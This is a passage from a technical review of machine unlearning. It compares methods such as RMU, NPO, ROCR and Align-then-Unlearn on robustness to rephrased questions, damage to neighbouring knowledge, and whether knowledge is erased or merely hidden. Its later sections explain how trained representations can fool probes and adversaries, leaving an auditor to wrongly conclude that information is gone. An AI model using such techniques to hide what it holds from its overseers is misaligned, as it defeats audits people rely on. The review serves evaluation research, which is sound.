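- The indirect question asks how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred, so the model has to work out which disaster that was.

Each question has 15 variants, ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank sentences. One language model wrote the variants for training and another wrote those for testing, so that a method can't succeed by learning one model's style. The indirect questions appear only in the test. As in Singh and colleagues' work, a fact counts as forgotten only if no variant reveals it.

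The questions that the model should still answer form 16 tiers of decreasing closeness to the topic. The nearest tier covers the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers cover the Columbia disaster, then other accidents and space missions, and the five most distant tiers appear only in the test. Separate questions copy the form of a forget question but change the subject, such as Usain Bolt's time over 100 metres, or use one of its words in another sense, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep. Others test general knowledge. The retention score uses the average answer rather than the worst.

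Peleg and colleagues first trained each method on data like that of Singh and colleagues, with only direct forget questions and no retain questions from the nearest tier. They then repeated the training with SUITE's data, which adds reverse questions and the finer retain questions. The table shows the percentage of Challenger facts that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model retained after training.

| | Earlier data: direct | Earlier data: direct or indirect | Earlier data: reverse | SUITE data: direct | SUITE data: direct or indirect | SUITE data: reverse |
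|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 8 | 68 | 96 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After RMU training on the earlier data, the model still gave correct answers for only 4% of the facts under direct questions. This rose to 80% when indirect questions were added and 100% under reverse questions. The corresponding figures for JensUn, which changes output probabilities, were 0%, 0% and 12%. Changing hidden states, as RMU does, therefore did not make forgetting robust here.

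Peleg and colleagues found that the RMU model's answers broke down whenever a prompt contained the capitalized word "Challenger", but not when it contained "challenger". RMU had apparently tied its disruption to a token in the prompt. Direct questions contain that token, while the indirect and reverse examples don't, which likely explains RMU's pattern.

NPO failed differently. Training on direct questions suppressed answers such as "73 seconds" but not the answer "Challenger", so 92% of the facts survived under reverse questions. This fell to zero once the training data included reverse questions. SUITE's data improved the overall results of every method except RMU, and improved retention for most of them. With the earlier data, JensUn's average on the retain questions fell from 51.1 to 45.7, and its accuracy on the nearest tier fell from 44 to zero. With SUITE's data, the average was 49.1.

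These comparisons come from one topic and one small model. With 25 facts, each fact is worth 4 percentage points, so JensUn's 12% is three facts. Reverse questions about a topic also share the same answer, the topic's name, so a method can pass or fail nearly all of them depending on whether it stops the model from saying "Challenger".

Peleg and colleagues also ran a larger test in which they made three models forget all four topics in turn. On the Llama model, 14% of the facts survived JensUn under the worst of all the question types. Only 3% survived an improved version, JensUn++, which also trains the model to switch to a refusal partway through an answer. Adding questions in French and Spanish, role-playing prompts and other tricks raised these figures by at most 2 percentage points for any method. Plain questions asked from different directions had already exposed most of the leaks.

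### Whether a semantic target would do better

SUITE's comparison doesn't include a method with a semantic target, so its results apply to Align-then-Unlearn only by analogy. RMU's failure shows that a method can change hidden states without removing a concept. But Align-then-Unlearn's penalty, unlike RMU's, depends on the text the model is about to generate.

If the method suppresses King's name better than facts about him, as its loss implies, it should prevent the model from answering reverse questions such as "Who wrote *The Shining*?" more reliably than direct ones such as "In which town was Stephen King born?" To answer an indirect question, such as where the author of *The Shining* was born, the model has to identify King before it can recall the town. Unlearning might disrupt that step, so the model could fail the indirect question and still answer the direct one. This pattern would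 be roughly the reverse of RMU's results, but nobody has tested the prediction.

A semantic target also offers limited help with reworded questions. The text encoder ensures that the target covers many wordings of an answer, but the language model's hidden states can still differ between wordings of a question. The loss applies only to contexts in the training texts, so a new question may produce hidden states that training never changed. Align-then-Unlearn therefore has to generalise from a finite set of contexts, just as NPO does. SUITE's evidence on training data is probably relevant, because if more varied forget questions helped most token-level methods, more varied passages and questions about King may help Align-then-Unlearn too.

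A method can also be somewhat robust to rephrasing without a semantic target. TULIP, a method by Kim and colleagues, suppresses the output vector of each answer token at the layer where that answer forms. They tested it on reworded TOFU questions, using a score based on how hard it is to distinguish the unlearned model from one that never saw the data, with a maximum of 1. Rewording the questions lowered TULIP's score only from 0.89 to 0.81, but lowered NPO's from 0.24 to 0.06. RMU's score rose from 0.14 to 0.18, but its results varied too much between runs for the rise to mean much. These rewordings are milder than SUITE's reverse and indirect questions, so TULIP might still fail on those.

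### Redirecting the concept

Rank-One Concept Redirection, or ROCR, gives stronger support to the idea of working with concepts. Ye and colleagues introduced it in June 2025, the same month as Align-then-Unlearn. It changes how the model represents the name "Stephen King" when it reads it, so that the model recalls facts about someone else. In their main illustration, that person is Donald Trump. The method requires no training:

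1. Run the model on five sentences that contain King's name. At the name's last token, record the average input $k$ to the final matrix of one feed-forward network, and the average hidden state $h_{\text{King}}$.
2. Do the same with sentences about Trump to get the average hidden state $h_{\text{Trump}}$.
3. Edit the matrix so that the input $k$ produces its old output plus the difference $r=h_{\text{Trump}}-h_{\text{King}}$.

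To protect other knowledge, ROCR uses a null-space projection, as KUDA does. If $P$ is the matrix that projects onto directions absent from a large sample of Wikipedia text, the edit simplifies to

$$\Delta W=\frac{r\,k^{\top}P}{1+k^{\top}Pk}.$$

An input $k_0$ from the Wikipedia sample has $Pk_0=0$, so its output doesn't change. For King's input, the output moves by $r$ times $\frac{k^{\top}Pk}{1+k^{\top}Pk}$. If $k^{\top}Pk=9$, for example, the output moves by 90% of the intended shift. Once the projection is available for a model, each edit takes about 21 seconds.

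Ye and colleagues tested four forms of question about the 200 people from RWKU. One form requires the model to spell the answer letter by letter, which makes it use tokens that the forget texts don't contain. The table shows how much each method reduced the probability of the correct answer in Llama 3 8B, as a percentage of its original value. Rejection tuning trains the model to reply that it doesn't know.

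| Form of question | Rejection tuning | NPO | ROCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 58.1 | 46.8 | 71.5 |
| Fill in the blank | 34.0 | 53.4 | 59.6 |
| Multiple choice | 5.7 | 19.6 | 24.5 |
| Letter by letter | 19.2 | 17.3 | 28.7 |

ROCR was best on every form and did less damage to retained knowledge. Its largest loss on questions about that knowledge was 7.8%, compared with 21.3% for NPO. Results on Mistral 7B were more mixed. NPO reduced fill-in-the-blank answers by 55.2%, compared with 44.9% for ROCR, and letter-by-letter answers by 79.5%, compared with 22.2%. However, NPO also nearly destroyed the model's ability to spell out retained answers.

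These results show that forgetting can carry over to new forms of question better when a concept's representation is edited than with the token-level baselines, but it still depends heavily on the question's form. The reduction for multiple choice is only a third of that for ordinary questions, and the edited Llama model still gave the correct letter a probability of 54%, compared with 25% for guessing.

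ROCR also probably fails on some questions that don't name King. Its edit takes effect when the model processes his name, which appears in the benchmark's examples for all four forms. The edit may do nothing for "Who wrote *The Shining*?", which doesn't contain the name. Align-then-Unlearn should be strongest on that question, so combining the two methods is worth trying. ROCR also makes the model state falsehoods about a real person, for example that King served as the 45th president. That may be worse than a refusal, especially if the person asked for the deletion.

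### A test protocol

A fair test of Align-then-Unlearn would ask for the same facts in several forms and report each form separately. With King's pen name, Richard Bachman, as the fact, the forms could be:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct | What pen name did Stephen King use? |
| Fill in the blank | Stephen King also published novels as Richard ____. |
| Reverse | Which novelist wrote as Richard Bachman? |
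| Indirect | What pen name did the author of *The Shining* use? |
| Multiple choice | Which pen name did Stephen King use? (A) Richard Bachman (B) Robert Galbraith (C) Mark Twain (D) George Orwell |
| Letter by letter | Spell out Stephen King's pen name one letter at a time. |

The procedure below mostly follows Singh and colleagues and SUITE, with some additions for a semantic target.

1. Choose about 25 facts per person whose answers are hard to guess, and confirm that the original model knows them. Keep them separate from the facts in the stopping questions.
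2. Write about 15 variants of each open-ended question, using a different language model from the one that wrote any training questions. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) suggests which kinds to include. After unlearning with a relative of NPO, the correct answer was likeliest when the English rewording involved a modal verb, a subordinate clause or a change of sentence type, such as from a question to a command. Changes of word order helped least.
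3. Ask each variant on its own and again after three unrelated questions with their answers.
4. Have a language model judge the responses, and check a sample by hand. The judge should also flag gibberish, since a broken model reveals nothing.
5. For open-ended forms, count a fact as forgotten only if no variant reveals it. For multiple choice, shuffle the options and compare average accuracy with guessing, because a worst-case count would mostly record lucky guesses.
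6. Average over variants for the facts that the model should keep. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) does this because a reworded question can lead to a different but equally valid answer.
7. Ask similar questions about someone the model has never encountered, to measure how often guesses pass for knowledge.

Each method should unlearn the same people from the same texts and stop at the same accuracy on the stopping questions. Align-then-Unlearn would have an advantage if its accuracy rose less than NPO's from the single direct question to the worst case over all the open-ended forms.

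Even then, the advantage might come from changing hidden states in general rather than from the meaning of the target. To separate the two explanations, the developer could repeat the run with the same texts about King but replace the embedding of his name with a random vector, adjusting $\tau$ so that the penalty starts at a similar strength. If the model still forgets King equally well under every form of question, the target's meaning isn't responsible for the robustness.

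## Measuring what else the model loses

Unlearning can lower a model's general ability, such as its reasoning or writing, and it can remove neighbour knowledge, such as the cast of *The Shining*. A good result on one is weak evidence about the other. For example, Align-then-Unlearn left the model's score on a broad exam almost unchanged but removed a good deal of neighbour knowledge.

### How averages hide local damage

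Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, trained an image classifier on 100 kinds of object and had it unlearn aquarium fish. They measured accuracy separately on the four other kinds of fish and on the 95 unrelated classes. A method called DELETE cut accuracy on aquarium fish from 90% to under 1% and on the other fish from 80% to 3%, while accuracy on the unrelated classes fell only from 85% to 82%. An average over all 99 retained classes would have dropped by only about 6 points, because only four of them are fish.

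They found a similar pattern with text. They trained a classifier to label hateful sentences about LGBTQ people as normal, then tried to make it unlearn those labels. After they applied a method called SalUn, accuracy on harmless sentences about the same people fell from 95% to 58%, while accuracy on all other sentences fell from 86% to 81%.

RWKU therefore tests neighbour knowledge separately. Jin and colleagues followed the links on each person's Wikipedia page to find related people and things, kept the popular ones that were not part of the target, and wrote 11,379 probes about them. The table shows Phi-3-mini's scores on these probes and on MMLU. Higher scores are better.

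| | Neighbour: question-answer | Neighbour: fill-in-the-blank | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61.4 | 56.2 | 64.4 |
| Align-then-Unlearn, 50% checkpoint | 64.4 | 55.8 | 64.2 |
| Align-then-Unlearn, 35% checkpoint | 56.4 | 51.3 | 64.8 |
| Align-then-Unlearn, 20% checkpoint | 52.3 | 41.5 | 64.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 51.7 | 49.7 | 64.3 |
| NPO | 53.6 | 50.5 | 64.2 |

### What MMLU leaves out

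Spohn and colleagues base their claim that Align-then-Unlearn preserves overall utility on its MMLU score. But MMLU scores hardly changed under any method they compared. The lowest was 63.0, for a method that trains the model to prefer invented facts about the target and that lost far more neighbour knowledge than NPO. Since MMLU barely distinguishes that method from NPO, it can't show that Align-then-Unlearn preserves utility unusually well.

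RWKU includes four other utility tests, and Spohn and colleagues report none of them:

- Big-Bench-Hard, for reasoning
- TruthfulQA, for truthfulness
- TriviaQA, for factual knowledge
- a fluency score, based on how varied the model's wording is when it follows ordinary instructions

Jin and colleagues' results on Llama 3 8B show why these measurements matter. NPO lowered MMLU only from 65.7 to 64.8, but TriviaQA fell from 53.5 to 41.2. Another baseline adds a "control vector" to the hidden states while the model runs, to imitate a model that lacks the target knowledge. It also left MMLU at 64.8, but the reasoning score fell from 42.3 to 26.3 and TriviaQA to 17.9. On Phi-3-mini, gradient ascent and NPO changed all four scores very little. This is only mildly reassuring, since Phi-3-mini's TriviaQA score started at 15.1 and had little room to fall.

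MMLU also doesn't require the model to write anything, because the test compares the probabilities of the listed answers. *Learning What to Forget* measured multiple-choice accuracy and writing separately, and found a large gap between them for a method called JensUn. After unlearning a tenth of TOFU's authors with JensUn, Llama-3.1-8B still scored 65.3 on MMLU, down from 66.6, but its answers had a win rate of only 11% against the original model's, where 50% would mean no change. JensUn did much better on RWKU, at 46.5%, so the damage depends on the data and settings. Nobody has published this comparison for Align-then-Unlearn.

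### The price of forgetting

One way to compare methods is to divide the points each removes from the forget score by the points it removes from the neighbour score. A higher number means less damage for the same amount of forgetting. On question-answer probes, for example, Align-then-Unlearn at its strictest checkpoint lowered the forget score by 32.1 points (from 47.4 to 15.3) and the neighbour score by 9.1 (from 61.4 to 52.3), a ratio of about 3.5.

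| | Question-answer | Fill-in-the-blank |
|---|---|---|
| Align-then-Unlearn, 35% checkpoint | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Align-then-Unlearn, 20% checkpoint | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| NPO | 3.9 | 4.3 |

The ratio means little at the 50% checkpoint because the neighbour score rose on one kind of probe and fell by only 0.4 on the other. At the 20% checkpoint, Align-then-Unlearn does about as well as the token-level methods on question-answer probes and clearly worse on fill-in-the-blank probes. The paper's text and table disagree about where the forget score of 13.5 belongs, but this makes little difference here. If the text is right, the two ratios become 3.7 and 2.2.

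The ratio falls as forgetting gets stronger. Between the 35% and 20% checkpoints, the model lost another 10.6 points on fill-in-the-blank probes about the target and 9.8 points on those about its neighbours, so the method was hardly selective at that stage. The 35% checkpoint's better ratios therefore don't show that the method beats NPO, because the NPO model had forgotten more.

Comparing methods at equal forgetting is fairer. If scores change linearly between checkpoints, Align-then-Unlearn would score about 49.8 on fill-in-the-blank neighbour probes at NPO's level of forgetting, compared with 50.5 for NPO. At gradient ascent's level of forgetting, it would score about 45.5, compared with 49.7 for gradient ascent. On question-answer probes, it would score 53.0 at NPO's level of forgetting, compared with 53.6 for NPO.

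These comparisons have another weakness. The "before" scores in Spohn and colleagues' table are identical to the averages that Jin and colleagues published for 100 people, so they aren't the starting scores of the 15 people tested. The rise from 61.4 to 64.4 at the mildest checkpoint may simply mean that the 15 people's neighbours were easier to begin with. If their true starting score was 64.4, the question-answer loss at the strictest checkpoint is 12.1 points instead of 9.1, and the ratio falls from 3.5 to about 2.7. Comparing checkpoints with each other avoids this problem because they all use the same 15 people.

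Spohn and colleagues argue that a single target embedding gives "more precise control" over what the model unlearns. Their results don't support this if precision means sparing related facts. They acknowledge that the model also loses neighbouring knowledge and suggest that embedding-based unlearning may overgeneralise.

### Why nearby knowledge suffers

The penalty applies to every predicted embedding whose similarity to the target embedding exceeds τ. For τ = 0.5, these are all the embeddings within 60 degrees of the target. They include whatever the encoder places that close to King, whether or not the developer wants the model to forget it.

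Suppose the similarities to "Stephen King" are 0.8 for "the author of *The Shining*", 0.5 for "Jack Nicholson in *The Shining*" and 0.2 for "Portland, Maine". The developer wants to remove the first and third and keep the second. No threshold τ does this, because any τ low enough to penalise the birthplace also penalises the actor. A different description of King would change the similarities, but the penalty would still depend only on closeness to one vector, which doesn't separate facts about King from facts about other people.

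Damage can also reach predictions that lie outside the cone, because the model uses the same weights for many subjects. Take one matrix in the model and suppose that King produces the input $k$. The smallest change to the matrix that moves its output for King by $r$ is

$$\Delta W=\frac{r\,k^{\top}}{\lVert k\rVert^2}.$$

For another input $k'$ of the same length, the output moves by $\cos(k,k')\,r$. If Dean Koontz's input has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to King's, the output for Koontz moves 60% as far, even if the penalty never applied to a text about him. KUDA's null-space projection limits this kind of spillover, but Align-then-Unlearn has no equivalent.

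The penalty may also make the model worse at reading about the target, since predicted embeddings reflect the prompt as well as the model's memory. If a user pastes in a programme that lists Stephen King as the guest speaker and asks who is speaking, the predicted embedding should be close to the target because the upcoming words are King's name. The model can answer without stored knowledge, but the loss is the same as if it had recalled the name from memory. Training against such predictions could therefore stop the model from copying or summarising information the user has just supplied. If someone asked a company to delete their data, the model might then be unable to handle an email they wrote.

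This follows from the loss, but no experiment has measured it. A developer could test it by asking the model questions about short passages containing invented facts, such as a news item in which King opens a bakery in Oslo. The model can't have learned the fact in training, so a correct answer must come from the passage. If accuracy falls after unlearning for King but not for the same passage with a different name, unlearning has impaired the model's ability to read passages about King.

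### Closeness predicts damage in image models

The clearest evidence that unlearning a concept does more damage to closer concepts comes from image generators. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) took a version of Stable Diffusion that could draw 60 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object, made it unlearn the style "Abstractionism", and measured how well it still drew other styles. The closer a style's text embedding was to that of "Abstractionism", the worse the model retained that style. The researchers describe this negative correlation as strong.

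They traced the damage to the matrices that turn the prompt's embeddings into the vectors the image network reads. A linear map can't move nearby points far apart unless it stretches distances a great deal, so changing its output for one style also changes its output for similar styles. The measured changes in these vectors were larger for styles more similar to "Abstractionism", as this explanation predicts.

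In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that some of this damage is unavoidable. They call two concepts entangled when prompts for them produce overlapping internal activations. To measure this, they ran many prompts for each concept through Stable Diffusion and calculated the share of a target's activations that lie close to those of a neighbouring concept. This share, $\kappa$, was 0.89 for "dog", 0.81 for "horse" and 0.27 for "castle".

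Under two assumptions about how activations affect pictures, they proved the bound

$$\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target, $\gamma$ limits how far the activations of other concepts move on average, and $L$ describes how quickly the chance of drawing a concept can change as its activation moves. If $\kappa$ is above zero, no method can remove the target completely without moving the activations of at least one other concept. At equal erasure, the minimum movement for "dog" is about 3.3 times that for "castle" (0.89/0.27). With STEREO, the most aggressive method tested, the neighbours of "dog" actually moved 3.4 times as far as those of "castle".

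After unlearning "horse" with a method called ESD, the model no longer drew horses when the prompt named them, but it could still draw donkeys. However, a prompt about a jockey could make it draw a horse again. STEREO largely prevented this but visibly damaged the model's drawings of donkeys and zebras.

Wang and colleagues compared thirteen methods on five targets:

| | Target suppressed when named | Target returns through context | Neighbours preserved |
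|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

None of the thirteen methods, including those designed to protect other concepts, suppressed the named target more than 90% of the time while preserving more than 80% of its neighbours.

The theorem limits how far activations move, which isn't the same as limiting how badly the model draws a donkey. The evidence from pictures is also weaker than the theorem suggests. When Wang and colleagues added five more targets, damage to neighbouring concepts still tended to rise with entanglement, but none of the correlations was individually significant. Their targets were objects rather than people, and they tested no language models, so applying the result to King is an analogy.

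A better text encoder might not solve the problem either. The encoder in FLUX, a newer image generator, showed no measurable overlap between the five original targets and their neighbours. Yet when ESD removed dogs, cats or castles from FLUX, the model preserved only 36% to 41% of the neighbouring concepts, but at least 95% of unrelated ones. This suggests that in Align-then-Unlearn, an encoder that clearly separates King from Koontz would make the penalty more selective, but the language model's own representations of the two writers could still overlap.

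### Separating a concept from its neighbours

Several methods try to protect neighbours by telling the training procedure what they are. Lee and colleagues have a language model list concepts similar to the target, and they put the text embeddings of these concepts into the columns of a matrix $C$. They then remove from each gradient $g$ the part that would affect those concepts:

$$g'=g-C(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}g.$$

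Of the safeguards tested, this one best preserved related styles and objects, although two others preserved unrelated concepts slightly better when the targets were objects.

A developer could apply the same idea to the target embedding. Suppose King's vector is (0.8, 0.6) and Koontz's is (1, 0), so their similarity is 0.8. Subtracting the part of King's vector that points towards Koontz leaves (0, 0.6). This new target has a similarity of 0.6 to King and 0 to Koontz, so a threshold of 0.3 would penalise only King. Nobody has tested this with Align-then-Unlearn, and subtracting many neighbours might leave little of King's vector.

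CLReg, the method in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, instead changes the language model's hidden states so that the two kinds of text are easier to separate. It averages the hidden states of each text into one vector and adds this loss to an existing unlearning method:

$$L_{\text{CL}}=-2T\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\cos(f,f^{+})-\cos(f,r)}{T}\right)\right].$$

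Here $f$ is the vector for a forget text, $f^{+}$ is the vector for a paraphrase of it, $r$ is the vector for a retain text, and $T$ is a positive constant. Retain texts very close to the forget text have the most influence, which is useful because they are most at risk.

The researchers measured entanglement as the spread within the forget and retain groups divided by the squared distances of the groups' averages from the overall average. On MUSE's news articles, adding CLReg to SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, cut entanglement from 92.2 to 11.1. On TOFU, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the same combination improved forgetting and raised utility from 0.67 to 0.70.

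Better separation didn't always protect retained knowledge. On the news articles, adding CLReg to SimNPO made forgetting much stronger but lowered the score on retained questions from 47.8 to 42.4. CLReg protected retained knowledge more clearly over four successive unlearning requests. Retained knowledge fell by 37.1% with SimNPO alone and by 3.0% with CLReg added, although each request produced weaker forgetting with CLReg. CLReg also needs retain texts, and it increased training time on TOFU by 34% to 49%.

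Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ICED*, break a representation into named parts. They work with CLIP, a model that places images and captions in the same vector space. A second model lists the concepts that appear in the images to be forgotten, and CLIP's text encoder turns each into a vector. ICED then approximates an image's vector $z$ as a sum of a few concept vectors, by finding non-negative weights $w$ that minimise

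$$\lVert Cw-z\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1,$$

where the columns of $C$ are now the concept vectors and the second term pushes most weights to zero. A picture of a turtle on a beach might get weights of 0.6 for "turtle", 0.3 for "sand" and 0.1 for "water".

Training uses three losses. One separates the target concept from the rest of the image's representation. Another trains the model to produce a vector rebuilt from the other concepts, with the weights of the target and its synonyms set to zero. The third is CLIP's ordinary training loss on retained images. When the model unlearned box turtles, accuracy on them fell from 68.0% to 1.2%, while accuracy on the retained classes rose from 48.7% to 50.7%. But accuracy on a separate set of object photographs fell from 25.8% to 20.9%.

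In an ablation, the preservation losses improved accuracy on retained classes. When the model unlearned aeroplanes with the forgetting loss alone, this accuracy fell from 66.6% to 40.5%. Adding the loss that rebuilds the rest of each image raised it to 55.9%, and using all three losses raised it to 74.6%.

The same idea might help Align-then-Unlearn. The developer could break a predicted embedding into parts such as "Stephen King", "horror fiction" and "film adaptation", and penalise only the first. But Lin and colleagues show that removing one concept changes another's score in proportion to their overlap, so highly overlapping concepts remain hard to separate. The developer would also need a list of related concepts.

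### Token-level methods spill over too

Unlearning can damage neighbouring knowledge even without a semantic target. In *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, researchers made a model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris. The model also unlearned that the capital of Italy is Rome, about 75% as strongly. The effect tended to be stronger for countries closer to France, but it was very weak in languages with other alphabets. The researchers suspect that the model was mostly forgetting how to understand the English word "capital" in that context.

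Their remedy, Disruption Masking, changes a weight only if its gradient for unlearning and its gradient for preserving the retain examples have the same sign. This rule blocks many harmful changes, whereas an ordinary retain loss is meant to repair damage after it has happened.

Another way to be selective is to choose which tokens to unlearn. In the sentence "Stephen King was born in 1947", lowering the probability of "1947" removes the fact, while lowering the probability of "was" mainly damages the model's English. ATWU, the method in *Learning What to Forget*, learns this distinction without labels. A small scorer uses each token's hidden state to assign it a weight between 0 and 1 in the forget loss. Training alternates between the language model and the scorer. Retain training keeps restoring the probability of common words such as "was", so their forget loss stays high, and the scorer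 shifts its weight to tokens that the model can forget without conflicting with retain training. A penalty keeps the average weight near a chosen level so that the scorer can't select every token or none.

On RWKU, ATWU made Phi-3-mini forget ten people at once. It reduced the worst-case score on forget questions by 81.4% and the score on retain questions by 22.7%, while NPO reduced them by 47.6% and 39.1%. Most of ATWU's advantage over NPO probably comes from its underlying loss, which weakens as a token becomes unlikely. A similar loss without learned token weights reduced the two scores by 78.0% and 26.1%.

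These percentages can't be compared directly with Align-then-Unlearn's scores, because the researchers removed ten people at once and used a language model to judge several versions of each question. The percentages still show that token-level unlearning has become considerably more selective than the gradient ascent and NPO baselines Spohn and colleagues used.

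## Checking whether the knowledge is gone or hidden

When the similarity to the target embedding falls below the threshold, one prediction head can no longer predict King from the hidden states of one layer. The knowledge may be gone, or the model may still hold it in a form this head can't decode. The difference matters most for models that anyone can download, because their users can retrain them or train their own probes (small models that detect information in hidden states).

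### What realignment can establish

Spohn and colleagues argue that alternating unlearning with realignment "goes deeper than masking the output", because each realignment improves the head and the language model then has to remove more of the concept to avoid the penalty. This argument would be strong if every new head were the best available detector of King, but realignment trains the head to predict upcoming text of every kind. If King's name comes next at one position in a thousand, missing it every time adds only about 0.001 to the average loss, so realignment does little to make the head detect a faint trace of him.

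Even the best possible head can score low when the hidden states still contain information about the concept. Suppose the hidden states at some position imply that King comes next with probability 0.2, and that anything else would be unrelated to him. The best prediction has a similarity of 0.24 to the target embedding, by the formula given earlier. This is below a threshold of 0.3, so the penalty would be zero. But if King's usual probability is 0.001, he is 200 times more likely than usual at this position, and a classifier trained only to detect him could use that difference.

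The order of the last two stages also matters, because if training ends with unlearning, the final similarity comes from a head fitted to an earlier version of the model.

### An adversary that scored at chance

Earlier work on text classifiers gives a reason to distrust this kind of score. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a small network to classify tweets as positive or negative, and tried to keep its internal vectors from revealing the writer's race. (The race labels were predictions based on location and wording.) They trained a second network, the adversary, to predict race from the vectors, and trained the first to make the adversary fail. Random guessing would be right half the time.

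After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, which looks like complete removal. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the first network and trained a new classifier on its vectors, using the same architecture and data as the adversary. The new classifier reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without an adversary, the figure had been 64.5%. So the training removed a good deal of the information, but one couldn't tell from the adversary's score that any was left.

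Making the adversary larger didn't help on this task. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten, the first network could no longer learn its main task. The leftover information also tended to involve rarer words, possibly because training hadn't updated their vectors often enough. If the same applies to language models, knowledge of King's lesser-known novels may survive unlearning better than knowledge of *The Shining*.

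Alternating training can produce this result because the model is trained only against the current adversary. Suppose one coordinate of a hidden state is +1 just before King's name and −1 elsewhere, and the adversary predicts King when the coordinate is positive. Training can make those predictions wrong by reversing the signs. Once the adversary learns the new rule, further training reverses the signs again. Averaged over training, the adversary may be right about half the time, even though the coordinate identifies King perfectly throughout. A classifier trained after the model has stopped changing quickly learns the rule.

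Align-then-Unlearn freezes the language model during realignment, which gives the head time to adapt to the model's changes. This should help, but neither of two similar measures that Elazar and Goldberg tried worked better than their other remedies. They restarted the adversary from new random weights every few passes, and they let it train for a while before it influenced the first network.

Sign reversal also happens in language models. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish passages a model had memorised, such as a standard software licence, from paraphrases it hadn't. They tested each probe on a passage it had never seen, so that it couldn't succeed by recognising particular words. They then trained the model to shrink the difference that the probes relied on. Afterwards, new probes got almost every label wrong. Swapping each probe's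 two answers would have made it accurate, so the information was still there, though an auditor might conclude from the low accuracy that it was gone.

For this reason, Rupa and Andy use the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. This also raises the score of a useless probe, so they compare the result with the scores of probes trained on shuffled labels. In their main test on a 70-million-parameter model, 5% of the shuffled-label scores were above 0.929, so even an accuracy of 0.9 would not have been evidence of remaining knowledge.

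### Suppressing an answer without erasing it

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proved that a model's output can reveal almost nothing about an answer that its hidden states still contain. The proof uses the model's last step, in which the matrix $W$ turns a hidden state $R$ into one logit per token. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so if moving $R$ along a direction $v$ raises all the logits equally, information stored along $v$ can't affect the next token.

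Let $S$ be the meaning of the right answer, $C$ the prompt and any text written so far, and $Z$ the next token. The position of the hidden state along $v$ is $\mu_S$, which depends on the answer, plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest amount by which a step of length 1 along $v$ moves any logit, after subtracting a shift common to all of them. Under these assumptions,

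$$I(S;R)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\sigma^2}\right),\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\ \le\ \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely the answers spread along $v$, which for a normal distribution is the variance. With a variance of 15, a noise variance of 1 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the hidden state contains at least 2 bits about the answer, enough to pick one of four equally likely options. The output contains at most about 0.002 bits. The first bound doesn't depend on the output matrix $W$, so changing only $W$ can't erase the information in the hidden state.

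The theorem shows that knowledge can be suppressed without being erased, but not that any particular method does this. The two bounds also aren't quite comparable, because the second is conditioned on the prompt and the first isn't. A hidden state that encodes only the question already carries some information about the answer, such as that it will be a year.

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a generative probe on each layer of several unlearned models. Each probe starts as a copy of the model's output matrix. They kept the language model frozen, trained the probe on 80% of the forget questions to produce the answers from that layer's hidden states, and tested it on the remaining 20%. In one example from MUSE's news articles, the question is what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, and the right answer is 2005. After NPO, the model answered 2004, but the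 probe at layer 28 produced 2005. Two other unlearned models also gave wrong answers, while the outputs of their probes began with the right year.

The same pattern appeared on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. On the news articles, the models' outputs reproduced almost none of the text, but the probes recovered a significant amount of it from several layers. RMU's result on WMDP's biology questions is especially relevant to methods that change hidden states. RMU had the lowest, and so best, multiple-choice score of the methods compared (31.2, against 42.5 for NPO), and it had done well in earlier tests with linear probes. But it leaked substantially more than the others under generative probes.

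A multiple-choice probe only ranks a few options at one position, so a small disturbance there is enough to make it fail. The generative probe is also a linear map, but it is a more sensitive test because it is trained on whole answers and each token it generates goes back through the frozen model before it generates the next.

It also makes false alarms more likely. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the probe has about 131 million adjustable numbers and may learn some facts from its own training questions. TOFU's forget set has 400 questions about only 20 authors, so a test question may concern an author whose genre and home town the probe learned during training. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, avoids this by testing probes on people or things that were not in their training data. Comparisons between unlearning methods are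 more reliable than absolute scores because the same kind of probe is used for every method.

### Training against the probes

The remedy that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose is to include the probes in the unlearning objective. Their method, probe-adversarial representation suppression (PARS), minimises

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)+\alpha L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{\ell}L_{\text{probe}}^{(\ell)}(\theta,\phi_\ell^*),$$

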